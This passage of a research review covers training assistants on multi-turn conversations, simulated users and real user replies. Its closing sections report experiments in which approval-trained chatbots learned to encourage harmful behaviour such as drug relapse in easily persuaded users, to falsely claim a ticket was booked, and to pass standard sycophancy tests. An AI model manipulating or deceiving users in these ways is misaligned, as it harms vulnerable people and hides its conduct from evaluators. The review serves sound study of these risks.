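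The experiment also lacks a version trained on ordinary multi-turn conversations, without rewards for collaboration. Training on more conversations that continue past the first answer might have been enough to stop the model from repeating the original question. Given the drop in accuracy, supervised training may also have disrupted many of the model's behaviors, including this repetition.

### Several turns without a reaction

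Even when a model is trained on long conversations, its reward may not depend on how the user reacts to what it writes. Li and colleagues built AutoInteract, which turns coding tasks into conversations where a simulated user clarifies the request, changes requirements or reports bugs. The model being trained writes only the final answer, which is scored by automatic tests. The model therefore learns to combine what the user has revealed over several turns, but its answer can't affect what the user does next.

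This was enough to improve coding in conversations. On a multi-turn version of a competitive programming benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 37.2% to 50.6%, while training on the original single-turn tasks raised it only to 38.0%. Removing the multi-turn conversations from the training data lowered the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's average score across several benchmarks from 34.0 to 28.2. Replacing the realistic users with one fixed set of instructions lowered the average only to 32.0.

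The training did not save users effort. In a test on software projects with a simulated user, the 27B model solved more tasks after training, but its score for the corrections it needed from the user also rose, from 2.91 to 3.44. The 4B model's score rose from 3.78 to 6.58. We might expect this from a reward that counts only the final result, but a model that gets further with a task may also give the user more to correct.

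### The choice of simulated user

An assistant trained on a simulated user's reactions may learn habits that suit the simulator better than people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. The language models that scored each conversation were given the simulated user's goal, which the assistant had to infer.

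The researchers trained one assistant with an ordinary chat model playing the user, and another with a user simulator they had first trained on real users' messages. In comparisons by 283 people, the first assistant won only 50.6% of the time against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1%.

This makes CollabLLM's success with people more surprising, because it also learned from a role-playing chat model. CollabLLM's reward included success at specific tasks, and its human study covered only writing, so its gains may not carry over to everyday chat.

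The results also fit the idea that a partner model helps only when the task depends on the partner. Training with the realistic simulator had the largest advantage over role-play training in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and no significant advantage in maths or coding. But the largest gains over the untrained assistant were in qualities that most users would appreciate, such as clarity, detail and cultural sensitivity. The assistant may have learned to respond better to users in general rather than to tell them apart.

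Varied partners helped less than the results from games would suggest. On a benchmark of real requests, Suh and colleagues found that giving the role-playing user different personalities, such as an impatient one, produced a better assistant than plain role-play did, but not a better one than opening each conversation with a real user's first message. A chat model given a new personality may still react to most answers in much the same way.

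In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a more realistic user simulator on human conversations, the private notes that Jin and colleagues had collected from users, and 13 awkward behaviours, such as withholding a preference or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users.

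The simulator also generates a private thought before each message. In a further experiment, a coaching model read this thought and the message, then wrote a short note on how the agent's previous reply could have been better. The training gave each token *y* of that reply a weight:

weight = *σ*(*β* · [log *P*(*y* | conversation, note) − log *P*(*y* | conversation)])

The function *σ* keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how sharply it responds. Tokens that seem better given the note receive more weight. This weighting raised the average score to 31.1, although the trained agent is given neither notes nor thoughts when it is used.

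Of these methods, this one comes closest to rewarding an assistant for anticipating what a user thinks but doesn't say. But the thoughts are invented, and all nine users in the main test were language models, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would hold with people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports a smaller experiment in which assistants did better when their reward came from the simulated user instead of an outside judge.

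### Learning from real replies

Developers of popular chatbots already have a great many real reactions in their logs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message, *o*, to judge the answer before it. They show the model the conversation *x* with and without this message and compare the probabilities it gives to each token *y*ᵢ of the answer:

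*A*ᵢ = log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) − log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so *A* is negative and training makes those words less likely. The method needs no ratings because it relies on the model's existing ability to understand a complaint. Over many conversations, the model should learn to avoid such complaints.

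The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model's score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The two Olmo models made small gains.

These are improvements in how a model answers people in general. The researchers also tested whether continued training could adapt it to individuals, but only with simulated users who had distinct preferences. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the original collection had no second message to learn from, and Jin and colleagues found that users often keep their dissatisfaction to themselves. Training on replies therefore does little to teach an assistant to notice a user who is disappointed but polite.

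### Learning which users to manipulate

A user's approval can also reward a partner model that works against the user. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about urges such as returning to drugs. The researchers made some users *gameable*, meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The others rewarded appropriate advice.

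Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers could change its response to nearly the same request by describing the user as easily persuaded instead of independent. The chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

This is clearer evidence of adaptation than most of the results for helpful training, because the researchers varied the user and kept the rest nearly the same. The training also met the main conditions from the games, since users varied, their descriptions gave usable cues, and the best reply depended on the user. But the chatbot only had to recognize a type of user from a written description, not work out what an individual believed.

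In another setting, the assistant learned to claim that it had booked a ticket after getting an error message that the user couldn't see. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much with the therapy chatbot, even when they made up to 75% of its training data.

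Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users from the original model. A chatbot that misbehaves only with a rare type of user will look normal in a test that doesn't include such users.

The experiments show what a model can learn from an approval reward, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed situations in which manipulation would increase the reward, and they used language models to supply the ratings. The models they trained were small and from 2024, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

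Later research has studied manipulation with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured separately how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants that exploit users' vulnerabilities. Measuring manipulation in a finished model does not show that training on approval caused it. Williams and colleagues showed that causal link in simulation.

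The question also applies to newer methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, learning from a user's replies amounts to optimizing for what that user wants from the assistant. This should improve answers for most users, but it could lead to more bad advice for a user who responds warmly to it, even if scores on general benchmarks improve.
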